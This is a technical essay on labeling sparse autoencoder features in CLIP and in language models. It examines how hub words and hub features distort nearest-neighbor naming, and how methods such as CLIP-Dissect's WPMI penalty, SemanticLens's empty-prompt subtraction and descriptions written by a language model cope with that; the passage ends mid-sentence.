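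A threshold is a weak defense against hubs because it is the same for every word. If a hub has an average score m · c of 0.20 and another word has 0.05, the hub needs only 0.22 more from a particular feature to reach a threshold of 0.42, while the other word needs 0.37. The hub therefore passes with a weaker link to the feature. A high threshold removes many bad labels, including those of features that match no word well, but hubs can still be overrepresented among the labels that remain.

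The effect of a ratio test depends on which candidates it compares. It can compare the best word for a feature with the next best word, or the best feature for a word with the next best feature. The table applies both versions to the invented example, in which "graphics" is the nearest word to all five features but is correct for only two.

| Rule | Correct labels | Wrong labels | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
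| Nearest word, no filter | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Nearest word, score of at least .31 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Best word scores at least 2.0 times the next word | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Same test, with "fog" missing from the vocabulary | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Best feature scores at least 2.0 times the next feature | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The test rejects "graphics" as the label for f1, f2 and f3 because the correct word scores close behind it in each case, but it doesn't supply the correct label. It also fails when the correct word is missing. Without "fog", f3 scores .30 for "graphics" and .12 for the next word, a ratio of 2.5, so the test accepts the wrong label.

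Synonyms cause the opposite error. If the vocabulary contained both "graphics" and "graphic", the two words would probably score almost the same on f4 and f5, and the test would reject two correct labels. A larger vocabulary is less likely to be missing a word but more likely to contain near-duplicates, so the same ratio becomes a stricter test.

When features compete for a word, "graphics" drops out because its two best scores, .37 and .36, are almost equal. "Zebra", "sunglasses" and "fog" each have one feature far ahead of the others, so f1, f2 and f3 get their correct labels. This version does act against hubs, since a hub by definition scores well on many features. But f4 and f5 lose a correct label because they share a concept. SAEs often have several features for one concept, such as the two bridge features in Discover-then-Name, so this loss could be common.

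### What the SAE's bias does to the scores

Zaigrajew also ran the matching with and without the SAE's pre-activation bias, a constant vector b that the SAE subtracts from an activation before encoding it and adds back after decoding. A decoder vector p describes a step away from b, while a word's text vector t describes a position in the space. To make the two comparable, a researcher can either add b to p or subtract b from t, and these choices affect hubs differently.

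Adding b to the feature gives

(p + b) · t = p · t + b · t

The last term depends on the word but not the feature, so it works exactly like the bonus m · c in the previous section. The bias usually ends up near the average activation, and the average image vector is close to words that suit almost any picture. Adding the bias therefore moves these words up in every feature's ranking.

Subtracting b from the word gives

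p · (t − b) = p · t − p · b

The last term is the same for every word, so it doesn't change the order of the inner products. The cosine also divides by the length of t − b, which can change the order somewhat.

Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, measured how a constant shift affects the way CLIP sorts photographs into named classes. They moved the image and text vectors toward each other along a fixed vector g, which gave each class name t a bonus of −g · t. When the shift made the average image and text vectors coincide, the rank correlation between a class's bonus and the number of photographs assigned to it averaged 0.74 over ten data sets. The experiment used image vectors rather than decoder vectors, but the algebra is the same.

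The treatment of the bias also changes what a fixed cutoff means, even if the order of the words stays the same. Suppose a feature's two best words score 0.30 and 0.12, a ratio of 2.5. If a constant adds 0.10 to both, the ratio falls to 1.8 and the label fails a cutoff of 2.0. If the constant subtracts 0.05 from both, the ratio rises to 3.6. A rule based on the difference between the scores would give 0.18 each time. A cutoff of 0.42 or 2.0 therefore can't be reused when the treatment changes, and a change in the number of surviving labels doesn't show which treatment gives better names.

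### An attempt that failed

Hugo Fry (hugofry on LessWrong) tried something similar in 2024 and got no useful labels. In *Towards Multimodal Interpretability*, Fry had trained an SAE on a CLIP image model with photographs from ImageNet. Fry took each feature's encoder direction, which determines how strongly an input activates the feature, and mapped it into the space that CLIP's images and texts share. The candidate labels were sentences of the form "A photo of a …", one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Fry computed the cosines, converted them to probabilities and looked for classes with a high probability.

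In a comment under the post, Fry wrote that this "did not work at all". As far as Fry could remember, decoder vectors didn't help either, even when shifted by the decoder bias. Fry spent less than a day on the attempt and planned to return to it, so the failure is weak evidence that the method can't work on such features. But it shows that a plausible version of the method can fail on an SAE whose features looked meaningful from their top images.

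Another reader thought the result would be surprising if the features capture only what matters to CLIP, rather than directions along which the data happen to vary a lot. Such a direction could have consistent top images without matching any caption.

Another possible reason is which layer of the model the SAE was trained on. Rao and colleagues used CLIP's final image vectors, which CLIP's training had already aligned with text. Fry had to map features from an inner layer into the shared image-text space first, and the model's own path from that layer to the space isn't linear. A direction that the model combines with others may end up at an uninformative point in the space when it is mapped alone.

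Features may also have no text counterpart. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* reports that most SAE concepts in these models activate almost exclusively for images or almost exclusively for texts. Many still form meaningful image-text pairs, as measured by how well their directions align and how often they activate together on matching images and captions. An image feature may therefore have a text partner that points in a somewhat different direction. This separation is part of the modality gap.

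The list of candidates was also narrow. ImageNet's class names include many dog breeds but no words for smiling or the color turquoise, both of which Discover-then-Name found among its features. According to another comment under Fry's post, the top images for dog features mixed many breeds, so no single class name would have been right for them.

The conversion to probabilities could also have caused part of the problem. If one class has a cosine of .30 and the other 999 have .10, a plain softmax gives the best class a probability of 0.12%, compared with 0.10% for an even split. CLIP avoids this by multiplying the cosines by a learned factor, about 100 in the released models, but Fry's description doesn't mention one. The factor doesn't change the order of the classes, though, so a good match would still have come first.

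Hubs could also be the cause, but the reported result can't confirm it. They would be the likely cause if the same few classes had topped the lists of most features, whereas a probability of about 0.1% for every class would point to the missing factor. For this kind of reason, the reader who replied asked what exactly "failing to work" meant.

### One text near many photographs

The clearest measurement of a hub in CLIP comes from Deguchi and colleagues, whose gibberish text displaced correct captions from first place in one CLIP model. They searched for such a text in each of ten CLIP-type models. All ten texts had a higher average similarity to the MSCOCO test photographs than the captions people had written for those photographs. The table shows the five models for which they also measured retrieval, with similarity scores converted to cosines.

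| Model | Average cosine, human captions | Average cosine, hub text | Correct first hits without hub text | Correct first hits with hub text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | .30 | .34 | 50.5% | 44.2% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | .26 | .28 | 57.0% | 52.4% |
| LAION CLIP, ViT-g/14 | .29 | .30 | 64.7% | 59.7% |
| Apple DFN5B, ViT-H/14 (378 pixels) | .33 | .41 | 70.4% | 41.1% |
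| AltCLIP | .25 | .26 | 57.9% | 50.4% |

The model that started with the most correct first hits also lost the most, dropping 29 percentage points after a single text was added. Better retrieval on ordinary captions therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has no potential hubs. AltCLIP lost 7.5 points to a text whose average was barely above that of the human captions, because a hub only needs to be slightly ahead to rank first.

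The damage was much smaller further down the lists. For the Apple model, the share of correct captions among the first five results fell only from 51.0% to 46.4%, since one text can fill only one of the five places. Researchers who show the five nearest words instead of one should therefore be less exposed to a single hub, though still exposed to a group of hubs, such as several words for photographs.

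This applies to feature labels only to the extent that decoder vectors resemble photograph embeddings. The hub texts benefit from the mean of the photograph embeddings, but an SAE's bias can represent the component that all photographs share, so the mean of its decoder vectors may point elsewhere. The experiment also shows that hubs depend on the queries. Deguchi and colleagues chose the texts using MSCOCO photographs, and on nocaps, which contains other kinds of objects, the texts beat human captions in only five of the ten models.

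The words in the hub texts are a useful hint for anyone compiling a vocabulary. Several of the texts contain "photo" or "photographer", and Deguchi and colleagues suspect this is because such words are frequent in CLIP's training captions. Any list of common English words includes "photo", "color" and similar words. They could be correct labels for features that respond to a photographic style, but they are worth checking if they label hundreds of features.

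Zaigrajew's threshold of 0.42 would have excluded even the Apple model's hub text on average, but it would also have excluded the average human caption in every model in the table. If cosines between decoder vectors and words fall in the same range, the threshold would reject many correct names. They may fall in a different range, because a decoder vector represents one concept and a photograph usually contains many.

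### Top output tokens in language models

A language model needs no separate text encoder for labels. Its unembedding matrix already contains the token vectors that it uses for its predictions. A program can put a feature's decoder vector p in place of the context's vector and read off the tokens with the highest scores. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compute

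score(u) = norm(p) · u

where u is a token's vector and norm is the normalization that the model applies before its output. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the top ten tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". For another, they are forms of "your" in several languages.

Such a list describes what a feature promotes, which can differ from what activates it. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* therefore uses two vectors per feature, one from the encoder and one from the decoder. Liu and Deng likewise compare the encoder vector with the model's input tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the first layers had coherent output tokens, but many had coherent input tokens. In the last layers, the reverse was true. An early feature has to act through all the later layers, so a meaningless list of output tokens may just mean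 that the researcher should have checked the feature's input tokens instead.

Inner products create an opening for hubs that cosines don't have, because

p · u = |p| |u| cos(p, u)

The length of p is the same for every token, so of the two lengths, only that of u can change the order. A token with a long vector scores higher on the features it is aligned with and lower on those it points away from, so it appears more often at both ends of the rankings.

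A token's vector length can greatly affect how often it appears in the top ten. Suppose there are 50,000 tokens whose cosines with the features are drawn at random from the same normal distribution around zero. An average token is in the top ten for 0.02% of features, which requires a cosine 3.54 standard deviations above the mean. A token whose vector is 50% longer reaches the same score with a cosine 2.36 standard deviations above the mean, which happens for about 0.9% of features. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, it would be in the top ten for about 150, compared with 3 for an average token. Real directions are not random, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive the rankings are to vector length.

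The shared mean m of the decoder vectors has a similar effect. In the same random model, a bonus m · u of one standard deviation puts a token of average length in the top ten for about 0.55% of features, 28 times the usual share. A component c shared by every token vector u doesn't change the ranking, because it adds the same amount, p · c, to every token's score for a feature. A researcher who wants to remove these hubs should therefore look at m first.

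The normalization multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight, so entries with large weights count more for every feature, and tokens with large values in those entries can rank higher on many features' lists. Normalizing one feature at a time is also an approximation, because the model normalizes the whole activation. Liu and Deng compared versions with and without normalization and found rank correlations of about 0.88 to 0.99, but for attention scores, not for token rankings.

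Popular tokens are harder to dismiss here than in CLIP, since common tokens are often the right prediction for a full context. However, the model never has to predict a token from a single decoder vector alone. If "the" tops a feature's list, the feature may raise the probability of "the" and still represent something else. Scaling all token vectors to length 1 would remove the advantage of long ones, but it would also change what the list measures, because the model uses these lengths when it predicts text. Such scaling also didn't reliably remove hubs in the comparisons between tokens described in the previous section.

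### Filters for token lists

Liu and Deng do not accept every token list as a label. They considered 23 measures and chose three that overlapped only moderately:

- Levenshtein similarity, which is high if the spellings of the top ten tokens differ by few letters, as in "http" and "https"
- the average cosine between the vectors of the top ten tokens
- the entropy of the scores of the top 100 tokens, which is low if a few tokens stand far above the rest

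A feature counts as semantic if it passes all three tests. The cutoffs are the medians in one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. On average over all layers, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. In Gemma-2-9B, 50.5% of features passed with cutoffs at the 25th percentile and 10.0% with cutoffs at the 75th. The pattern across layers changed much less than the totals did.

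To check the filters, Liu and Deng showed the top five tokens of each sampled feature to another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and asked whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers matched the filters' results on roughly nine features in ten. The sample contained only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three, so agreement on borderline features is probably lower.

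Each filter examines one feature at a time, so none counts how many lists a token appears on. If the same ten related tokens topped the lists of 500 features, all 500 could pass. A list can also pass with a hub in first place if the other nine tokens are related, because the two similarity measures average over all 45 pairs of tokens and the hub is in only 9 of them. A researcher who reads all ten tokens would probably notice the hub, but a program that uses only the first token as the label would assign it.

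Tokens with similar spellings don't necessarily share a concept, either. The top ten for one feature that passed the filters consists of "Ex", "ex", "EX", "exh" and similar strings. This list may well accurately describe a feature that promotes words beginning with these letters. But the filters would also pass a set of junk tokens with similar spellings and vectors, and junk tokens were the typical hubs when Nielsen and colleagues compared tokens with each other.

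Liu and Deng also tested whether a feature influences the tokens on its list. In 16 layers of two models, they took up to 100 semantic features per layer, switched each one off on a text that strongly activates it, and measured the change in the score of its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. For comparison, they switched off a non-semantic feature with a decoder vector of similar length at the same position in the text. This changed the same token's score by a median of 0.02 to 0.13. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

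This is good evidence that the features promote these tokens, but it doesn't test for hubs. A token with a long vector would also lose much of its score when the feature is switched off, because the feature does raise that score. The small effect of switching off the comparison features is more informative, because if the top tokens were hubs for every feature in the layer, their scores should have changed noticeably then too. However, the comparison features had failed all three filters, and Liu and Deng matched them on decoder vector length, not on how strongly they were active. The result therefore counts against hubs that affect the whole dictionary, but not against a token that is wrongly on a few hundred of the 16,384 lists.

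## Naming a feature from the inputs that activate it

A program can also name a feature from the inputs that activate it most, without using the feature's own vector. This works for a neuron or SAE feature in any layer, because the program only has to compare the inputs with words. If it compares them using embeddings, hubs can affect which words it chooses.

### How CLIP-Dissect works

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, name the neurons of an image model with the help of CLIP. They need a set of N images, which don't have to be labeled, and a vocabulary of M concepts, usually 20,000 common English words. The method has three steps:

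1. CLIP embeds the images and the concepts, and the program fills a table with N rows and M columns. Each entry is the inner product of one image vector and one text vector, so the column for "zebra" shows how well that word suits each image.
2. The program runs the same images through the network under study and records how strongly the neuron responds to each one. This gives a list of N activations.
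3. A similarity function compares the list with every column of the table, and the concept with the most similar column becomes the label.

Oikarinen and Weng tested four similarity functions. The simplest is the cosine between the list and the column. Rank reorder rearranges the activations to match the concept's ranking of the images, then measures how far the result is from the original list. The other two, WPMI and SoftWPMI, penalize concepts that fit many neurons.

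### The penalty for popular concepts

WPMI stands for weighted pointwise mutual information. It uses only the set B of images that activate the neuron most, 28 in the published tests, and gives concept t the score

WPMI(t) = log p(t|B) − λ log p(t)

The first term measures how well the concept fits the neuron's images. For each image, the program multiplies the image's inner products with all the concepts by a constant a and converts the results to probabilities with a softmax. Multiplying the concept's probabilities over the images in B gives p(t|B).

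The second term measures how well the concept fits neurons in general. Oikarinen and Weng estimate p(t) by averaging the concept's fit over all neurons in the layer:

p(t) = (1/|C|) Σ p(t|Bⱼ)

Here C is the set of neurons, and Bⱼ contains the top images of neuron j. Suppose two concepts fit a neuron equally well, but the first fits every other neuron just as well and the second fits none of them. The second concept then scores higher by λ log |C|.

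Without the penalty, WPMI is a form of nearest-word naming. If x̄ is the average embedding of the n images in B, the formula for the softmax gives

log p(t|B) = an (x̄ · t) − z

where z is the same for every concept. The first term therefore ranks words by their inner product with x̄, which takes the place of the decoder vector. As before, x̄ can be split into the average m over all neurons and a remainder r, and every word gets a bonus proportional to m · t. Substituting this into the average for p(t) gives

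log p(t) = an (m · t) + log( average of exp(an (rⱼ · t) − zⱼ) )

so subtracting λ log p(t) removes the share λ of the bonus. With the published value of 0.6 for WPMI, 40% of it remains. The last term is an additional penalty that depends on how the concept's fit varies between neurons.

To see the effect, suppose the five features from the earlier example make up a whole layer and each cosine in the table applies to all 28 of that feature's top images. With a = 2, the value Oikarinen and Weng used, the sunglasses feature f2 has the following scores.

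| Concept | log p(t\|B) | log p(t) | WPMI with λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunglasses | −34.6 | −36.2 | −12.9 |
| graphics | −32.9 | −29.7 | −15.1 |

"Graphics" fits the images slightly better, but the penalty ranks "sunglasses" first. The labels for f1 and f3 also become correct, and f4 and f5 keep "graphics", so all five labels are correct.

This success depends on which other neurons are in the layer. Because p(t) averages products of many probabilities, the few neurons that a concept fits best dominate the average. In the example, f4 and f5 supply more than 98% of it for "graphics". If the layer contained only f1, f2 and f3, "graphics" would still rank first for all three without a penalty. Its penalty would be much smaller, however, so f2 would be labeled "graphics" even with λ = 0.6. If a program labels one neuron alone, p(t) equals p(t|B) and the penalty can't change the order.

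SoftWPMI uses 100 images instead of 28 and gives each a weight w, which falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth. Each image contributes log(1 − w + w p(t|x)) to the concept's fit, where p(t|x) is the concept's probability for that image. Even at zero probability, the contribution is only −6.2 for the first image and −3.5 for the last, so one odd image can't rule out a concept that suits the others.

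Oikarinen and Weng set λ to 1 for SoftWPMI. The score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the concept's fit to the neuron and its average fit to all neurons, which has the same form as the inverted softmax described in a later section. Because only relative fit counts, an obscure word that fits no neuron well can still score high for the neuron it fits best.

### The last-layer test

Most neurons have no known correct label, but those in the last layer of an image classifier do, since each represents one class. Oikarinen and Weng tested labeling on the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet, with the 1,000 class names as the vocabulary. They ran the test with four sets of probing images. The table gives the average share of neurons that received exactly the right name, and the results for two of the sets.

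| Similarity function | Images used | λ | Average | CIFAR-100 images | ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | All | No penalty | 10.4% | 8.5% | 15.9% |
| Rank reorder | Top 5% | No penalty | 68.4% | 36.3% | 89.8% |
| WPMI | Top 28 | 0.6 | 61.2% | 23.8% | 87.0% |
| SoftWPMI | Top 100, weighted | 1 | 76.8% | 46.2% | 95.0% |

Cosine and SoftWPMI use different images, so the large gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the penalty. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that cosine does poorly because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Rank reorder was right more often than WPMI, even though it also has no penalty. SoftWPMI beat WPMI, but besides having a larger λ, it weights the images and has a different softmax constant.

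Rank reorder also corrects for hubs to some extent, because it uses only the order of the images by their scores for a concept. Adding the same amount to all of a concept's scores doesn't change that order, so a concept gains nothing from being close to all images. Cosine depends on the average and spread of a concept's scores as well as on how closely they follow the activations. Some of rank reorder's advantage could come from this difference, but the test can't show how much.

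For the 20,000-word vocabulary, which often lacks the exact class name, Oikarinen and Weng measured how similar the label was in meaning to the class name. WPMI scored slightly higher than rank reorder (0.448 to 0.426). A penalty might matter more in a large vocabulary, which has more words that could become hubs, but the two functions still differ in the same other ways, so the penalty may not explain the gap.

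Setting λ to zero and changing nothing else would isolate the effect of the penalty. Oikarinen and Weng report only the values of λ they chose, and they picked 0.6 for WPMI because it gave the best results on this same last layer. If they also tried values close to zero, some penalty probably helped, but the size of the gain is unknown.

The last layer also suits such a penalty unusually well because each name is correct for exactly one neuron, whereas in a hidden layer the same name may be correct for many. Oikarinen and Weng tested SoftWPMI on hidden layers by asking crowd workers to rate whether the labels matched the ten most activating images. The labels averaged 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for labels chosen at random. The raters judged neurons one at a time and saw no labels from the other functions, so their ratings don't measure the penalty's effect.

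A label can also recur when the penalty is at full strength. Oikarinen and Weng show a selection of neurons from an early layer of ResNet-50, four of which SoftWPMI names "snorkeling". MILAN, which captions a neuron's top images, describes the same neurons with phrases about blue and green objects or "underwater". The repeated label looks more like a confusion between a color and the scenes where it is common than like a hub. Oikarinen and Weng describe the same kind of error in another network, where a neuron that probably detects stripes was named "zebra".

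### SemanticLens and the empty prompt

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use a more direct comparison. For each neuron, they collect the images that activate it most, usually 30, and crop them to the part that matters for the activation. They embed the crops with a CLIP-type model and average the vectors to get x̄, which represents the neuron. They then compare x̄ with the text vector of every label. Averaging weakens the influence of backgrounds and other details that only some of the images share.

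From each similarity, they subtract the similarity between x̄ and an empty prompt, such as "a photo of a" with no noun. If t₀ is the text vector of the empty prompt, the score of label t is

score(t) = cos(x̄, t) − cos(x̄, t₀)

This looks like a correction for labels that resemble everything, but the second term doesn't contain t. For any two labels t₁ and t₂,

score(t₁) − score(t₂) = cos(x̄, t₁) − cos(x̄, t₂)

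The subtraction therefore lowers the scores of all of a neuron's labels by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. If the empty prompt has a similarity of .27 to f1, the zebra feature, "graphics" falls from .31 to .04 and "zebra" from .30 to .03. WPMI can rank "zebra" first because it subtracts a different amount for each concept.

The empty prompt does help a program decide whether to assign any label. In one analysis, Dreyer and colleagues left a neuron unnamed if its best label scored less than 0.025 above the empty prompt. In another, they looked at neurons that a classifier used to recognize oxen and found three for which no label scored higher than the empty prompt. On inspection, these neurons responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen. A hub can still pass this check, as it can pass the fixed thresholds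 in the previous section.

The paper says that the subtraction leads to more faithful labels and refers to a supplementary experiment that varied the wording of the prompts. Putting each label into a phrase such as "a photograph of a …" raised the labeling score from 0.497 to 0.542 in the best configuration. A phrase changes each label's text vector differently, so it can change which label ranks first. Subtracting the similarity of the empty prompt can't change the order, so the experiment is no evidence for the subtraction.

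The published software works slightly differently. According to the documentation of the SemanticLens package, the program subtracts the embedding of the empty prompt from the embedding of the filled one, then computes the cosine. The score becomes

cos(x̄, t − t₀) = (x̄ · t − x̄ · t₀) / (|x̄| |t − t₀|)

The numerator again contains a shift that is the same for every label, but the score is also divided by the length of t − t₀, which varies between labels, so the order can change. This length is small for a label close to the empty prompt, and dividing by it magnifies the label's score. A vague word that is already slightly ahead could gain from this, so the software's version isn't a reliable correction for hubs either.

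The same supplement compares SemanticLens with CLIP-Dissect, which does have a penalty. For five networks and three vocabularies, Dreyer and colleagues generated images of each label with a text-to-image model and measured how strongly the images activated the neuron that had received the label. CLIP-Dissect scored higher in 9 of the 15 combinations, including all five with the largest vocabulary (1,344 labels), and SemanticLens scored higher in the other 6. These results weakly support the penalty, but CLIP-Dissect also differs from SemanticLens in that it weights its images and does not crop them.

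Dreyer and colleagues also counted labels in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. The most frequent was "dog", with 146 of 2,048 neurons, followed by "insect" with 34. This high count alone doesn't show that "dog" is a hub, because 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds and the vocabulary had no breed names. A network trained on these classes could easily have 146 neurons for dogs.

### SemanticLens on SAE features

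In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) applied this method to SAEs with 30,000 features each, trained on the last layer of several CLIP models. A second, smaller CLIP-type model embedded the top images and the vocabulary, which was the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The scores used the version of empty-prompt subtraction that can't change the order of the candidate names.

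For one model, 17,455 features were active on at least 20 images, and the method gave them 5,363 different labels. That is an average of 3.3 features per label used, which doesn't show whether there were hubs. The totals would be the same whether every label had three or four features or one label had 12,093 and the others had one each. Counting the features for each label would show which was closer to the truth, and any program that assigns labels can do this with little extra computation.

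The paper compares the SAE's 5,363 labels with fewer than 500 for the components found by principal component analysis, and takes the difference as a sign that SAE features are more diverse. This comparison favors the SAE because principal component analysis can produce at most one component per vector entry, or 1,024 for this model. More features will usually produce more labels, even if a few labels are hubs.

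The researchers also searched for strongly active features that scored low on every label. They found features for clip art, video game graphics and the outlines of US states, none of which the vocabulary covered.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Researchers usually name a language model's features by having another language model read the activating texts and describe what they have in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of SAE features on 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The model wrote a short description, such as one about verbs and prepositions that indicate a return or reversal.

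A program that describes a feature from the inputs that activate it doesn't run a nearest-neighbor search over a list of candidate labels, so a hub can't rank first. It also isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary that might lack the right word.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, use a similar pipeline for an SAE with 12,288 features that they trained on sentence embeddings. GPT-4o-mini reads the ten sentences that activate a feature most and writes a label, or marks the feature as unlabelable if the sentences have no clear theme in common. The labels include "Reference to Number 21" and "Rosetta & Rose Entities", which few fixed vocabularies would contain.

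Shin and Kim's pipeline uses cosine similarity only to choose which features to label. It selects features whose decoder vectors have a low average cosine with the other decoder vectors. This excludes the features closest to the shared mean, which are also the most likely to become hubs when a program searches among features.

Their measurements also allow a rough estimate of the shared mean's size in one SAE. The average cosine between two decoder vectors was 0.041. If this average includes the signs of the cosines, the mean of the decoder vectors, each scaled to length 1, has a length of about 0.20. The bonus m · c in nearest-word naming could then be at most about 0.20 for any word. Most words would get a much smaller bonus, but this maximum is large compared with the gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 that decided the wrong labels in the five-feature example.

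### Generic wording without hubs

Language models sometimes write vague descriptions, and the same vague phrase can recur for many features. Paulo and colleagues trace this to the choice of examples, although it looks like hubness in a list of labels. They found that descriptions based only on the passages with the highest activations were more specific but missed many weaker activations. Descriptions based on passages from the whole range of activations covered more of the weaker ones but were sometimes too broad.

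One feature responded to food, often leftovers. The model described it as food or events involving food when given the top passages. Given the wider sample, it wrote that the tokens often come before or after "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". Paulo and colleagues then asked a language model to use each description to distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. It was right 89% of the time with the first description and 54% with the second. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

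The wider sample sometimes produces a better description. For a feature that responds to "buffer" but also to "buff" and "Buffy", the broader description raised accuracy from 74% to 93%. Better examples could also repair the bad description of the food feature. Centering or a penalty on popular words could not, because the description didn't come from similarity scores. Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for counterexamples among features with similar decoder vectors, to test whether a description is precise enough to distinguish those features.

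### Where embeddings come back in

A program may then use embeddings to score the descriptions. Paulo and colleagues tested this method because it is cheap. Scoring 100,000 features costs about $50, compared with roughly $590 to $680 for two of the methods that use a large language model. They embed the description as a search query and compare it with passages that activate the feature and passages that don't. The score is the probability that a random activating passage has a higher cosine similarity to the description than a random non-activating one, so guessing would score 0.5.

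A description can't score high merely by being close to everything, because that raises its similarity to all passages alike and leaves their order unchanged. Consistent with this, descriptions assigned to features at random had a median score of 0.51, compared with about 0.68 for the real ones.

Hubs among the passages can still affect the score, because a passage that is close to almost every description will rank high whether or not it activates the feature. With 100 activating and 100 other passages, there are 10,000 pairs, and one hub among the others can rank above the activating passage in at most 100 of them. Each such hub therefore lowers the score by at most 0.01, so a good description would score badly only if there were many hubs.

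A larger problem is that embedding scores agree only weakly with human ratings. Over 81 descriptions that people had also rated, the rank correlation was only 0.32, compared with 0.69 for a method in which a language model judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Embeddings capture the topic of a passage better than the role of a single word, so a useful description can score low even without hubness. For example, one description of a feature for words such as "plus" got an embedding score of 0.43, although a language model could use it to predict the activating tokens fairly well.

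Other uses of embeddings are more exposed to hubs because they search for nearest neighbors among the descriptions. If a user types "deception" to find related features, the program ranks all descriptions by their similarity to the query, and a hub description could appear in the results of many unrelated searches. If a program merges descriptions that are nearly the same, a hub can connect two that have little in common. Both errors can occur even if the descriptions are accurate.

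The labels are most at risk when a researcher maps free descriptions to a fixed list of concepts, which they might do to count how many features represent each concept or to compare two models. The program then picks the listed word nearest to each description, as in the previous section, but with a sentence in place of a decoder vector. A language model could correctly describe f1 as "striped African animals", and the mapping could still turn this into "graphics". Keeping the original description next to the mapped word makes such errors easy to find.

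## Finding the feature that represents a given concept

A researcher may also start from a concept and look for the feature that represents it, for example to learn whether a language model has a feature for words that begin with s. The concept is then the query and the features are the candidates, so the hubs are features that rank first for many concepts.

In the example with five features and four words, this search compares the scores within each column of the table. The best feature is f1 for "zebra", f2 for "sunglasses", f3 for "fog" and f5 for "graphics", and all four choices are correct. "Graphics" still scores high on every feature, but this doesn't affect the other matches because the search compares features for one word at a time. However, a feature can now cause the same kind of error. Suppose a sixth feature responds to photographs of any kind and scores .31 with "zebra", "sunglasses"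 and "fog" and .33 with "graphics". It would be the best match for the first three words, giving it a k-occurrence of 3 compared with an average of 0.67.

### Concept directions

For CLIP, a text encoder can supply the concept's vector. For other models, researchers usually derive it from labeled examples. One way is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations and estimates the probability that the input contains the concept:

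p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the activation vector, σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The vector w is the probe direction. A concept activation vector is one such direction, perpendicular to the boundary that a linear classifier draws between examples of the concept and other inputs.

A simpler choice is the difference of means,

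v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation on inputs with the concept and μ₋ the average on inputs without it. It needs no training, but it includes everything else that differs between the two groups. If most of the zebra photographs show grassland, v points partly toward grass. A probe can give less weight to such a difference if the examples include grassland without zebras.

### Choosing by direction or by activations

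A program can choose the feature whose decoder vector has the highest cosine with the concept direction. Or it can ignore directions and choose the feature whose activations agree best with the labels. A common measure of agreement is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's activating inputs that contain the concept, and recall is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the feature.

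These two methods can choose different features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that how similar two features' decoder vectors are does not limit how similar their activations are, or vice versa, even if the SAEs reconstruct the model's activations perfectly. Two features can have the same decoder vector and never be active together, or have perpendicular decoder vectors and always activate in proportion to each other. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from language models, combines the methods by selecting SAE features by their activations and then using their decoder vectors as the concept's directions.

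### Why one feature can win for many concepts

In a search by direction, a shared mean gives a bonus to features instead of words. If c̄ is the mean of the concept vectors, the score of a feature f includes f · c̄ in every search, which favors features that point toward c̄.

The size of c̄ depends on how the researcher made the concept vectors. CLIP's text vectors have a sizable mean, since cosines between captions tend to be positive. When the concept vectors are differences of means, the size of c̄ depends on the choice of negative examples. If every concept has the same negative examples, c̄ is the average of all the μ₊ minus the shared μ₋. For example, if the positive examples are short, clean sentences and the negatives are random web text, all the directions point partly toward short, clean sentences, and a feature for such sentences could be the best match for many concepts. If the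 negatives for each concept are the examples of all the other concepts, and the groups are separate and equally large, the directions add up to zero and no feature gets a bonus.

A search by F1 has a different weakness, which is that F1 depends on the concept's base rate. If a share π of inputs contains the concept, a feature that is active on every input has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). The table compares this feature with one that is active only on inputs that contain the concept, but on only 20% of them.

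| Share of inputs with the concept | F1 of a feature active on every input | F1 of a precise feature with a recall of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | .67 | .33 |
| 20% | .33 | .33 |
| 10% | .18 | .33 |
| 1% | .02 | .33 |

The always-active feature scores higher than the precise feature for any concept whose share of inputs is higher than the precise feature's recall. Recall could plausibly be that low, since SAEs often split a concept among several features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that several studies have found SAE features active on more than 10% or even 50% of tokens. These features can be meaningful, as the title suggests, and still be the wrong match for most concepts.

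*MAxBench* uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead of F1, and takes each feature's best value over nine activation thresholds. If the feature is active on a share q of inputs, and active together with the concept on a share j,

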